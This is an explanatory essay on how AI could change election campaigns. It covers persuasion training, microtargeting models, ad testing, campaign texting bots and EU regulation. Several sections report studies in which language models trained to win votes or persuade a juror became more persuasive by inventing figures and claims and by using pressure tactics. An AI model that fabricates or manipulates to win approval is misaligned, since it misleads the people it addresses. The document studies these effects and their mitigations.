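El and Zou took the biographies of real US congressional candidates from a database called CampaignView. They used 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the speeches. Training had four steps:

1. The model gets a biography and writes two versions of a one-paragraph campaign speech, each with some reasoning first. Its instructions are to "stay faithful to the biography while making it as compelling as possible".
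2. Twenty simulated voters compare the two speeches. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini plays all of them, using a different life story for each. Every voter gives some thoughts on the speeches and then votes.
3. El and Zou keep the speech that most voters preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discard the other one.
4. They fine-tune the model on the winners, which makes it more likely to produce similar reasoning and speeches.

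This method is called rejection fine-tuning. In a second version, which El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each voter thought of the two speeches. These comments may show which part of the winning speech worked, while a vote only shows which speech won.

The voters' instructions described an election between two candidates, but both speeches were based on the same biography, so differences in record or party couldn't decide the vote. The trained model was tested against the original model in the same way.

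### Votes gained and harms added

Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the speeches for populist language and for "disinformation", which El and Zou define as any figure not in the biography.

| Model | Training | Vote, in points above an even split | Disinformation | Populist language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 5.70% | 26.69% |
| Qwen | Winning speeches | 2.41 | 6.97% | 30.01% |
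| Qwen | Winning speeches and voters' thoughts | 3.04 | 7.23% | 29.87% |
| Llama | None | – | 5.08% | 23.02% |
| Llama | Winning speeches | 4.16 | 6.41% | 24.45% |
| Llama | Winning speeches and voters' thoughts | 4.87 | 6.41% | 24.97% |

When El and Zou trained Qwen only on winning speeches, disinformation rose by 22.3 percent and populist language by 12.5 percent. Out of 1,024 speeches, about 13 more contained disinformation and 34 more contained populist language.

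El and Zou's abstract pairs these two increases, which came from Qwen, with a 4.9-point gain in vote share that came from Llama. Qwen gained only 2.4 points. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2 percent and its populist language by 8.5 percent. The abstract therefore slightly understates the rise in disinformation that accompanied the 4.9-point gain and overstates the rise in populist language. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, repeats the mixed figures.

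Increases in disinformation and populism can't explain most of Llama's 4.9-point gain in vote share. The shares of its speeches flagged for the two rose by a combined 3.3 percentage points. Even if each of those extra speeches had won every vote instead of half, they would have added only 1.6 points. If they had won 60 percent of the vote, they would have added 0.3. The rest of the gain must come from other changes in the writing, so a campaign that threw out every flagged speech might keep most of the advantage.

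### How reliable the increases are

The definition of disinformation is both too broad and too narrow. One candidate's biography mentions trials that sent a senator and 12 other defendants to prison. The definition would count a speech that mentioned 13 convictions as disinformation, even though the number is right, but it would not count a speech with an invented endorsement.

The populism measure flags phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", even if they suit the candidate. El and Zou accept that populism can express what the public really feels, but they count it as a harm because it often oversimplifies problems, erodes trust in institutions and sets groups against each other. They labelled 20 examples by hand for each of the two measures and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of each, so the model seems to apply the definitions well enough.

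The simulated voters don't resemble a real electorate. Their life stories come from a collection of character profiles that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up British actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou therefore repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. These profiles left out political party, and El and Zou drew the traits at random, so this group didn't resemble the real electorate either.

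With the second group of voters, the trained models gained between 4.0 and 7.1 points. Populist language rose in all four cases, by 19 percent on average. Disinformation rose a little in three cases and fell by 12 percent in the fourth, so the average change was zero. El and Zou suggest that populist language appeals to all sorts of people, while disinformation may work by appealing to worldviews and experiences found only in the life stories.

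Chance is a simpler explanation for why training seemed to raise disinformation much less in the second experiment. An untrained model writes its speeches before any voter sees them, so its scores shouldn't depend on who the voters are. But untrained Qwen scored 5.7 percent for disinformation in the first experiment and about 6.6 percent in the second. After training on speeches and voters' thoughts, it scored 7.2 and 7.1 percent, so the difference between the two increases comes almost entirely from the higher starting point in the second experiment.

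The same problem affects the size of the increase in populism. Untrained Llama scored 23.0 percent in one experiment and 20.9 percent in the other, a bigger difference than training made in the first experiment. Populist language rose in all eight comparisons, so that effect is probably real. The evidence on disinformation is much weaker. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and report how much its results varied, but not how much they would vary if they retrained the models.

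### Why votes can reward an invented figure

The voters see the two speeches but not the biography. "Crime fell by 40 percent" may sound more convincing than "crime fell", and a voter who can't check the figure has no reason to mark the speech down for it. The model is instructed to be faithful to the biography, but only the votes determine which speech is kept.

Even a small advantage changes what the model learns. Let $p$ be the share of speeches with an invented figure, and let $w$ be the chance that such a speech beats one without. Only pairs with one speech of each kind matter, and they make up $2p(1-p)$ of all pairs. The share of invented figures among the winners is therefore

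$$p+p(1-p)(2w-1).$$

If 6 percent of speeches contain an invented figure and these speeches win 60 percent of the time, 7.1 percent of the winning speeches contain one. A model that copied the winners exactly would show an increase close to the one El and Zou measured. They selected winners only once. If a campaign repeated the process ten times and the advantage stayed the same, the share of speeches with an invented figure would reach 29 percent.

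Real voters might behave differently because they know things that aren't in the speeches. El and Zou note that people could recognise a fabrication and punish it, which would make $w$ less than a half. Selection would then make invented figures rarer. Even in simulation, training for approval doesn't always make invented figures more common. When El and Zou trained Llama to write popular social media posts about news stories, the share of posts with invented figures fell by 15 to 29 percent.

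### Longer training in a simulated courtroom

The closest follow-up, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), replaces the election with a trial, using records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A small Qwen model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence, which makes fabrication easier to identify than in a campaign speech. The prosecutor's reward is the rise in the juror's stated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

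Before training, the prosecutor made up about one claim per trial. After 100 training steps with a stubborn juror, who initially put the probability of guilt at 10 percent, it made up more than six. Training also made the prosecutor much more persuasive. With the smaller of the two main models, it raised the juror's probability of guilt by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49 before training. By the end of training, 73 percent of trials with a neutral juror contained fabrications, compared with nearly all trials with the stubborn one. If voters respond like these jurors, campaigns may be most tempted to make things up when trying to win over the other party's supporters.

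Wei and colleagues also compared 42 persuasion tactics. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror were among those associated with the largest changes in belief, but so were some honest tactics, such as logical argument. The reward doesn't distinguish honest tactics from the others, so training can favour whichever effective tactics the model finds first.

Some of the fabrication was unintentional. Wei and colleagues found that models with more training were more likely to classify particular invented claims as true. These errors weren't the main problem, though, because the models used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics after the researchers trained them to recognise fabrications almost perfectly.

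Clear instructions and honest examples helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Penalties for bad tactics worked better and cut their use by more than half. But with penalties, training raised the juror's change in belief by only about 27 percent, compared with 75 percent or more without them. The best results came from combining penalties and instructions with honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini.

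These results make it more plausible that training on votes could produce false statements, although the evidence from the election experiment is weak. They come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the leading models of 2026. More capable models may not behave better. *MemeEconomy* (2026) tested ten models under simulated economic pressure. All of them behaved worse, and the largest effects were mostly in the most capable models. Misbehavior rose by 22 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 8 for Qwen3-8B. However, none of those models had been trained to win votes, and no published study has repeated the election experiment with a leading model.

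### From simulated voters to real ones

A model trained on GPT-4o-mini's votes might learn only how to win votes from GPT-4o-mini. El and Zou acknowledge that simulated voters may prefer speeches that resemble their own writing. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that small models trained to persuade one language model also became better at persuading two others. This is some evidence that the training carries over to other language models, but it doesn't show that it carries over to human voters.

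El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people, but only in a parallel experiment on sales. Thirty-eight participants compared pairs of product descriptions for 49 products and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent). The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9 percent of the time. This is good evidence that training a model on a simulated audience can help it persuade a real one. It doesn't show that the same would happen with voters, who often have a party loyalty that no speech will change.

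The participants didn't judge whether the descriptions were honest, so the test doesn't measure the harms. But research on political persuasion with real people suggests similar harms. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), one kind of training for persuasion made chatbots 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 points.

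### If both campaigns train their models

The trained Llama wins about 55 to 45 against the original. If both campaigns train Llama the same way, each should win half the vote again, but both will produce more populist speeches. Either campaign would then lose votes if it alone stopped. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain?"* traces the paper's title to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about traps like this, in which competition leaves everyone worse off.

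El and Zou describe this as a race to the bottom, but each model in their simulation learned from pairs of its own speeches and never had to respond to a rival that was also improving. Voters might also tire of populist language once they heard it from both sides, which would reduce its advantage.

Campaigns could easily try the method, since one training run takes an hour or two on a single high-end graphics processor. OpenAI rejected El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini for the election task because it blocks training on election content, but a campaign can download an open model and train it without permission. Penalties like those in the courtroom study would be harder to sustain, because a campaign that used them would probably lose some votes to a rival that didn't.

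### Training a model to choose the platform

The election experiment can't show whether training on votes makes platforms converge, because the two speeches in each contest were for the same candidate. It also can't show that the candidate's positions stayed the same. If a model had learned to promise a tax cut that the biography never mentioned, neither measure would have detected it unless the promise contained new figures or populist phrases.

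CampaignView also contains candidates' policy platforms, so a researcher could adapt the experiment to have two models each choose positions on a set of issues, learn from the platforms that won, and face each other again. Karten and colleagues came closer to this in their simulated society, where candidates proposed actual tax rates, but they didn't retrain the candidates on the winning proposals.

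Selection should affect policies differently from invented figures, because voters can see which policy a candidate proposes but not whether a figure is true. If most voters prefer a higher minimum wage, platforms that include one will win more often, and the model will learn to propose it. The median voter theorem predicts this, although a model trained on simulated voters would also learn their errors.

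Voters can't see whether the policy will work. In the pension example, simulated voters who vote once and never learn what happened to the fund would reward a promise of 65 every time. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the prospect of voters learning the results can stop officials from pandering. It would have no effect on a language model trained this way unless the simulation continued past election day.

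## Testing messages and tailoring them to each voter

A campaign can look better to a voter without changing its platform, by choosing which parts she hears about. It can also promise different things to different groups and tell each group only its own promise. AI makes such messages cheaper to write, test and deliver. The theory that platforms move towards the median voter's position assumes that voters see the whole platform, and targeted messages can make that assumption false.

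### When each group hears only its own promise

Suppose an electorate consists of farmers, students and drivers in equal numbers. Farmers want an irrigation scheme, students want a grant and drivers want a new road. After tax, each project would leave every member of the group that wants it £80 a year better off and everyone else £100 a year worse off.

| Platform | Farmers | Students | Drivers |
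|---|---|---|---|
| No projects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road only | −£100 | −£100 | +£80 |
| All three projects | −£120 | −£120 | −£120 |

Two thirds of voters oppose each project, so the median voter on each issue is against building it. If everyone sees the full platforms, a candidate who promises no projects beats any rival who promises one or more.

Suppose a candidate promises all three projects but tells each group only about its own. Voters who assume their project is the only one promised expect to gain £80, and they unanimously elect someone whose platform will leave each of them £120 worse off. The median voter on each issue no longer restrains the candidate, because only the people who want a project hear about it.

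A farmer might suspect that the candidate has made promises to other people too, or the rival might tell her. Economists who model targeted messages reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about what voters suspect and what rivals reveal.

### Rivals who reveal what the other side hides

Schipper and Woo (2019), in *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, reach the most optimistic conclusion. In their model, two candidates have fixed positions on many issues, and voters are unsure of those positions and may be unaware of some issues. Candidates can send each group of voters a different message, which may be vague or leave issues out but may not contain lies. Schipper and Woo prove that the election result is the same as if every voter knew about every issue and both candidates' positions.

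A farmer might not know that candidate A wants to build a road, and would prefer candidate B if she did. A won't mention roads to her, but B gains by raising the subject and stating her own position. The farmer can then assume the worst about A's position because A said nothing. In the model in *Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025), for any given voter, exactly one of the two candidates gains by revealing her platform. Private messages help B because she can tell farmers her position without also telling drivers, who like the road. If she had to send everyone the same message, she might lose more drivers than she won farmers, and so keep quiet.

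The result can fail if there is no real competition, if candidates can't target their messages, or if voters don't draw conclusions from a candidate's silence. Schipper and Woo find that letting candidates attack each other solves the last problem, because B can then tell the farmer about A's road directly.

Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, models an election in which only one side advertises. The challenger's policy is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and voters know only that the current policy is 0. Left-wing voters want −0.2, right-wing voters want 0.4, and he needs votes from both groups to win. He cannot win with public ads, because any change from the current policy is worse for one group.

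With private ads, he can tell left-wing voters that his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, and right-wing voters that it is between −0.4 and 0.8, whenever these statements are true. The policies in each range are, on average, just as good for the voters who hear it as the current policy, so both groups accept him. He therefore wins whenever his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, which happens 30 percent of the time. He never lies, but in almost every case one of the groups would have rejected him if it had known his exact policy.

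Voter polarization helps him. If right-wing voters want a policy of 0.5 instead of 0.4, they dislike the current policy more, and his chance of winning rises to 34 percent. Titova recommends publishing all campaign ads so that voters on both sides have the same information. The trick also requires evidence that voters can check, because they would ignore empty promises.

Voters may also not realise who is trying to influence them. In *Microtargeting, voters' unawareness, and democracy*, Van Gils, Müller and Prüfer (2025) model interest groups that spread disinformation through news platforms. In the model, microtargeting and voters' unawareness both make voters worse off, but only unawareness can change who wins.

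### When targeting changes the platform itself

The candidates in Schipper and Woo's model and the challenger in Titova's can't change their policies, so targeting can affect who wins but not what the candidates propose. *Electoral Competition with Strategic Disclosure* (2019) lets two candidates choose their platforms as well as their messages. Each can promise one project for one group, or none. A fraction $\rho$ of voters see both platforms in full, and the rest see only one position from each candidate, who chooses which one to show each group. Messages have to be true.

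Suppose voters fall into three groups of equal size, one of which is drivers, and all of them are fully informed. A candidate's promise to build a road makes each driver 15 percentage points more likely to vote for the candidate and everyone else 10 points less likely. The promise loses votes overall, because the drivers' gain of 15 is less than the other two groups' combined loss of 20.

If neither candidate promises a project, one might add the road and tell the drivers. Even if one of the other two groups also finds out, the third doesn't, so the change among uninformed voters is 15 − 10 = +5, compared with −5 among informed voters. Adding the road therefore gains votes overall if fewer than half of voters are informed.

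Wasteful promises can also survive when most voters are informed. Suppose both candidates have promised a road, and uninformed voters assume that a candidate has betrayed their interests unless she shows them a promise of their own. If she drops the road, uninformed drivers go from expecting a gain of 15 to fearing a loss of 10, a change of −25. Uninformed voters in the other groups don't believe that she has changed, so her only gain is 5, among informed voters. Dropping the road therefore loses her votes unless more than 25/30 of voters, or about 83 percent, are informed.

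In general, let there be $N$ groups, at least three. Let $u$ be the benefit to the favoured group and $d$ the cost to each of the others. Candidates can't avoid wasteful promises if

$$\rho<\frac{u-d}{(N-2)d},$$

and they never make them if

$$\rho>\frac{u+d}{Nd}.$$

Between the two limits, either outcome is possible. When candidates have to send everyone the same message, they make no wasteful promises as long as some voters are informed, however few. Attacks on the opponent help less than in Schipper and Woo's model, because they make an outcome without waste possible at every level of information but don't rule out the wasteful outcomes.

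The two models give different results mainly because they allow different amounts of information in a message. Schipper and Woo's candidates can describe their positions on many issues at once, while a candidate in the 2019 model can show each voter only one. She can't prove to the farmers that she has promised nobody anything, because that would take several messages. With only two groups, one message each is enough, and the waste disappears.

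In Julia Prummer's 2020 model, as Eldar and Hidir describe it, candidates advertise their platforms through media outlets with different audiences. Some voters have made up their minds, and the others learn about a change of platform only if an ad reaches them. A candidate can therefore move her platform towards the voters she is targeting without the rest noticing. As audiences split among more outlets, she can target more precisely, and platforms become more polarized.

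These results depend on how many voters know more about a platform than the campaign chose to show them, which *Electoral Competition with Strategic Disclosure* acknowledges is hard to measure. AI could lower that number by letting campaigns send more private messages, or raise it by helping rivals and journalists collect and publicize those messages.

### Ads that make people reconsider

Targeting has a different purpose in Eldar and Hidir's own model, where voters know both platforms, which can't change, but are unsure what they want. Ads prompt them to think about the issue, and each voter reacts according to her true preferences. A campaign makes no promises and chooses only who sees the ads.

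In one example, candidate A's platform is at 0 and candidate B's is at 1. Lucy's best guess is that her ideal platform is at 0.2. She votes for A with a probability of 73 percent and otherwise stays at home, because voting takes effort. Four times out of five, an ad makes her a little surer about A and raises that probability to about 80 percent. One time in five, it makes her doubt A and lowers the probability to about 40 percent. On average, the ad lowers the probability by about one point, so A should send it instead to someone who leans equally strongly towards B.

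Whether this holds more widely depends on how much effort voting takes for different people. If more people find voting easy than hard, as some survey evidence suggests, campaigns gain only by targeting groups that favour their opponent. They gain more by making some of those people unsure enough to stay at home than they lose by making others keener to vote. If more people find voting hard, campaigns target their own side and turnout rises. Either way, a campaign gains votes without moving its platform closer to any voter's views.

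### What campaigns gain by testing advertisements

To learn which messages work, Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns paid the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020 to test their video ads in randomized survey experiments. People watched either a campaign ad or an unrelated public service announcement, then said how they were likely to vote. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed the results for 617 ads in a 2024 article and later corrected a few of its numbers in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.

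| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Variation between ads (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

An ad one standard deviation better than average is about 50 percent more effective than the average ad. If effects follow a bell curve and the tests are accurate, the best of five ads should be nearly 60 percent more effective than average.

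The gains are much smaller in absolute terms outside a survey. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that an ad's effect on real votes is about a hundredth of its effect in the experiment. But testing costs little compared with airtime, and in their simulations campaigns do best when they spend 10 to 13 percent of their media budget on it. Larger campaigns gain more and pay about $50 less per vote than small ones, so testing makes money matter more in elections. The simulations assume that all ads lose the same proportion of their effect outside the survey, which nobody has checked.

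No simple rule identified the good ads in advance. Research assistants coded each ad for its tone, its messenger, the emotions it appealed to, and whether it gave facts about the candidate's policies or background. Hardly any of these features predicted success consistently across the three groups of elections, and features that seemed to help in 2018 often didn't in 2020.

This makes it risky to choose ads with a model trained on earlier campaigns, or with the synthetic voters that some Republicans used to test ads in 2026. AI is more clearly useful for producing ads to test. According to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*, the Republican firm Push Digital Group creates hundreds of ad variants automatically. Under the same assumptions as before, the best of 100 ads should be more than twice as effective as the average. In practice the gain would probably be smaller,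 because variants written by one model may be similar and testing 100 ads accurately requires many people.

Campaign messages of any kind may also have little effect late in a race between a Democrat and a Republican. Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments with real campaigns and found that contact with voters in general elections almost never persuaded a meaningful number of them.

### What tailoring adds

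Campaigns can test messages to find the one that works best overall, or tailor them by choosing the best one for each voter. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They tested ads about policy issues on some people, used machine learning to work out which ads suited which people, then tried those matches on others. When all the ads aimed to change opinion on the same policy, tailoring beat two simpler strategies by an average of 70 percent or more.

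Most of that advantage came from one of the two policies Tappin and colleagues studied. They also found no evidence that matching ads to more than one personal characteristic helped further. A campaign that knows a voter's party, for example, might gain little from also knowing her age, income and shopping habits. Tailoring had a smaller advantage when the researchers used it to choose which policy to discuss with each person.

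In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write new messages tailored to individual readers, using personal and political details the readers had provided. Among 8,587 participants, tailored messages changed opinion by 4.8 points and untailored ones by 6.2. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that tailoring backfires, but a large benefit is unlikely.

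Research on AI conversations since then is mixed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), personalization increased persuasion by less than a percentage point, much less than better training or instructions did. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found a larger effect in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, education, party and similar facts, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 percent of the debates where the two sides weren't equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as the humans. The participants were debating general questions, though, not choosing between candidates.

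These experiments mostly vary the argument for a fixed position, whereas the candidate in the example of the farmers, students and drivers gains by choosing which promise each group hears about. Tappin and colleagues came closest to testing this when they matched people to policies, but all the policies were public. The weak results for tailored wording are therefore not good evidence that hidden promises would fail.

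### Text conversations with voters

In 2026, a growing number of US campaigns and political groups used AI bots to text with voters. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes how clients of the vendor Convos load the candidate's biography, platform, policies and events into an AI agent, which then sends opening texts and answers questions. A competing product replies in the candidate's voice, drawing on the platform, voting record and approved messages, according to Mitchell (2026), in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns*.

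Most of the published figures come from vendors and their clients. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, the group Defend Our Courts used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided and offer to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 replied, or about 1 percent. Taylor won easily, but we can't tell from the result whether the bot had any effect, because there was no comparison group.

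Another vendor, Vector Political, told NPR for *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that 5 to 10 percent of people reply to its texts, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who reply go on to exchange ten or more. It also counted 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about 1 percent, which is closer to the rate of longer exchanges than to the rate of first replies.

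According to NPR, the bots also collect voters' views on what they want from their representatives, and campaigns use the answers to shape later messages. Ace Parsi, a Democratic House candidate in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used the bots to help people "feel seen and listened to". None of these accounts describes a campaign changing a policy because of what voters texted.

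A campaign that did so would be relying on a small group who chose to reply. This group could mislead the campaign, as unrepresentative constituents probably misled the politicians in Broockman and Skovron's study. The campaign could reduce the bias by comparing the people who reply with the respondents to a proper survey. The conversations are probably more useful for finding out what an interested voter wants to hear.

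In the 2019 model, a bot could make promises harder to hide because it isn't limited to one message. A farmer could ask what the candidate had promised drivers. But she would have to think of the question, and the bot would have to answer truthfully from material that the campaign had chosen. Convos trains its models entirely on a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). A rival could also pose as a farmer and then as a driver, question the bot each time, and publish any conflicting answers.

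Voters don't always learn right away that they are texting a machine. NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California have to disclose this in their first message, and that New Jersey was considering a similar rule. Campaigns & Elections reports that Convos encourages its clients to disclose it too. Nathan Rifkin, whose company organises and raises money for progressive groups, told NPR that the risks of using bots outweigh the benefits, because a bot may give false information or users may lead it to say "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice.

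### What European law restricts

The European Union regulates both the data behind targeted ads and some of the AI systems meant to influence votes. Its regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. A campaign may use personal data to target online political ads only if the data came from the person herself and she explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions. It also bans targeting people who are at least a year below voting age.

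Political ads in the EU must also carry a label that names the sponsor and discloses any targeting, and the regulation provides for a public repository of online ads. This comes close to the remedy Titova recommends. Meta and Google stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than operate under the new rules, so campaigns there have lost two of the main channels for targeted ads.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category until December 2027 at the latest. The Act separately requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious.

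The high-risk category excludes systems whose output people aren't directly exposed to, such as tools that organise or optimise a campaign's administration and logistics. A bot that texts voters to win their support would normally count as high-risk, but a forecasting model that only campaign staff consult probably wouldn't, even if they used it to choose the platform.

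## Changing voters' opinions instead of the platform

Most of the models so far hold voters' preferences fixed, so a candidate who disagrees with the median voter has to change her platform or lose votes. If she can persuade people, she can also move voters' opinions toward her platform, and her choice depends on what she would have to give up for each option.

Suppose a candidate's platform is at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, the median voter is at 4, and she wants to close the gap. Changing her platform upsets her donors and activists, and changing voters' minds takes advertising. If both drawbacks grow with the square of the distance moved, she does some of each, and more of the one with the smaller drawback for a given distance.

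| Cost of moving voters, compared with moving the platform | Her new platform | New median voter |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as high | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| The same | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A quarter as high | 5.6 | 5.6 |

When persuasion is cheap, she keeps most of her original platform. This example leaves out her rival, who can persuade voters too.

### Better ads can push platforms apart

Balart, Casas and Troumpounis (2022), in *Technological change, campaign spending and polarization*, model two parties that choose platforms and then buy ads. Some voters choose the nearer platform, and the rest, whom the model calls impressionable, respond only to ads. Let $y$ be the gap between the platforms and $F(y)$ the share of people who vote on policy, which rises with the gap because similar platforms give voters little to choose between. If $V_R$ is the share of policy voters who are closer to the right-hand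 party, and $e_R$ and $e_L$ are the amounts of advertising, that party's share of the vote is

$$F(y)\,V_R+\bigl(1-F(y)\bigr)\frac{e_R^{\gamma}}{e_R^{\gamma}+e_L^{\gamma}}.$$

The number $\gamma$ measures how effective ads are. When it is 1, a party with 60 percent of the advertising wins 60 percent of the impressionable voters. When it is close to 0, those voters split almost evenly no matter how much each party spends.

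Suppose voters are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the share who vote on policy equals the gap, so $F(y)=y$. Each party then spends $\gamma(1-y)/4$, measured in the share of votes that it would give up to save the money. If one party moves outward by a small distance $d$, it loses $yd/2$ of the vote because some policy voters are now closer to its rival. But fewer voters are now impressionable, so it also saves $\gamma d/4$ on ads. These are equal when

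$$y=\frac{\gamma}{2}.$$

At $\gamma=0.5$ the parties stand at 0.375 and 0.625, and at $\gamma=1$ they stand at 0.25 and 0.75. Making ads more effective by raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1 doubles the gap between the parties, even though their ads cancel out exactly in the vote.

In this model, AI would push platforms apart by making ads more convincing, but not by making them cheaper to produce. If the price of ads halves, both parties buy twice as many, spend the same amount and keep the same platforms.

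The result depends on the assumption that voters pay less attention to ads when platforms differ more. Balart and colleagues note that a 2008 model by Herrera, Levine and Martinelli, in which parties care about policy, has the opposite result, with parties holding down their spending by moderating their platforms. In *Mobilization with polarization and campaign spending* (2025), Balart, Casas and colleagues model ads that bring people to the polls as well as persuade them, and still find that more persuasive campaigns lead to more extreme platforms.

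Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2025), in *AI and Social Media*, also model the social media companies that sell the ads. In their model, competition between parties encourages these companies to rely on targeted ads instead of subscriptions. The ads polarize voters further, which weakens each party's reason to moderate, so the parties' platforms move apart too. This result depends on real competition between the parties, because the companies earn more from subscriptions when one party dominates.

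### Parties that profit from divided voters

In *Divide and Diverge*, Bonomi (2026) starts with two identical parties that want only power and finds that both gain when voters are divided. The result depends on the assumption that each extra unit of power is worth less to a party than the one before. Bonomi's main justification is that a party gives its first jobs and favours to its most loyal or capable people, so later jobs and favours benefit the party less.

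Suppose that voters form two equal camps, at −1 and 1, and that half the power is worth 70 percent as much to a party as all of it. After the parties choose platforms, a scandal or economic news makes every voter more favourable to one of them by the same amount. If both platforms are at 0, everyone votes for that party and it wins all the power.

A party can protect itself by moving towards one camp, which will then stay loyal despite moderately bad news. The first half of the power is worth 0.7 and the second half 0.3, so each party weights its own camp by 0.7 and the other by 0.3. The right-hand party's platform is therefore 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

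The table shows what happens as the camps move apart. Total power is worth 1, and the news can be worth up to 16 to a voter, in the same units as the squared distance between a platform and her ideal policy.

| Voters' camps | Platforms | Chance that each party keeps its own camp | Average value to each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | −0.4 and 0.4 | 10% | 0.520 |
| −1 and 2 | −0.1 and 1.1 | 22.5% | 0.545 |
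| −2 and 2 | −0.8 and 0.8 | 40% | 0.580 |

Between the first and second rows, only the right-hand camp becomes more extreme. Its chance of voting for the left-hand party falls from 45 to 39 percent. The left-hand party still gains, because the right-hand party follows its camp to a more extreme platform, which makes the left-hand camp more likely to vote for the left-hand party.

When an election involves several issues, parties gain most if voters who agree with each other on one issue also agree on the others. A campaign could therefore benefit from persuading voters who agree with it on taxes to agree with it on immigration too, even if overall opinion on immigration becomes no more extreme.

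If every unit of power were worth the same, both parties in the first row would stay at 0. Bonomi also finds that a larger bonus for winning a majority weakens the incentive to divide voters. The model therefore seems to fit legislatures, where a large minority has some influence, better than presidential races, where the loser gets almost nothing.

Bonomi shows that parties benefit from division, but the model doesn't include the cost of creating it. Because both parties benefit equally, each might prefer to let the other pay for it.

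### Keeping opinion easy to reverse

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) includes the cost of persuasion in its model. A ruling elite, such as a governing party, needs majority support for whichever of two policies it wants, and it may want the other one later. It can pay to change public opinion, but the cost rises faster than the number of people it persuades.

Suppose 70 percent of people support the policy that the elite wants now, and there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next term. Changing the minds of 10 percent of people costs a tenth of what the right policy is worth to the elite, and changing twice as many costs four times as much. Although the elite already has a majority, it pays to reduce support for its own policy to 63 percent, because a reversal next term would then cost much less.

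Now suppose a rival will take over next term and will always want the opposite of what the first elite wants. The rival could easily overturn a majority of 63 percent. The first elite therefore raises support to 82 percent, just enough that a reversal would not be worthwhile for the rival.

| Cost of changing 10 percent of minds, as a share of the policy's value | Support that a single elite chooses | Support that the first of two rivals chooses |
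|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 82% |
| 0.025 | 63% | 70% |

When persuasion is expensive, neither of the two rival elites changes voters' opinions, because a 70 percent majority is already safe. At a middle price, the first elite has to enlarge the majority to protect it from the second. When persuasion is very cheap, the first elite spends nothing, because the second could overturn even unanimous support. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, low costs lead both elites to push opinion towards an even split.

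Opinion in this model is most polarized when voters are evenly split. Because the model has only two policies, it can't represent people's views becoming more extreme, which benefits Bonomi's parties.

A single elite keeps opinion divided because it doesn't know which policy it will want later. If it expects to keep wanting the same policy, better forecasts counteract the effect of cheaper persuasion. If the elite in the example were 90 percent sure that it would want the same policy, it would reduce support only to 68 percent. The result for two rival elites assumes that they take turns in power and that only the ruling elite can change opinion. This fits governments better than election campaigns, where both sides try to persuade voters at once.

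### Whether voters follow politicians

These models assume that persuasion works. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz looked for evidence of persuasion by comparing people's views before and after campaigns, wars and economic upheavals. He found that when an issue became prominent, voters rarely switched to the politician who agreed with them about it, as they would if they were voting on the issue. Instead, they often followed the politician they already supported and adopted her view.

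Such comparisons can't easily show why people changed their minds. After the 1976 presidential debates, for example, viewers tended to adopt their preferred candidate's position on unemployment insurance. Democrats may have trusted Jimmy Carter's judgment, or his arguments may have convinced them.

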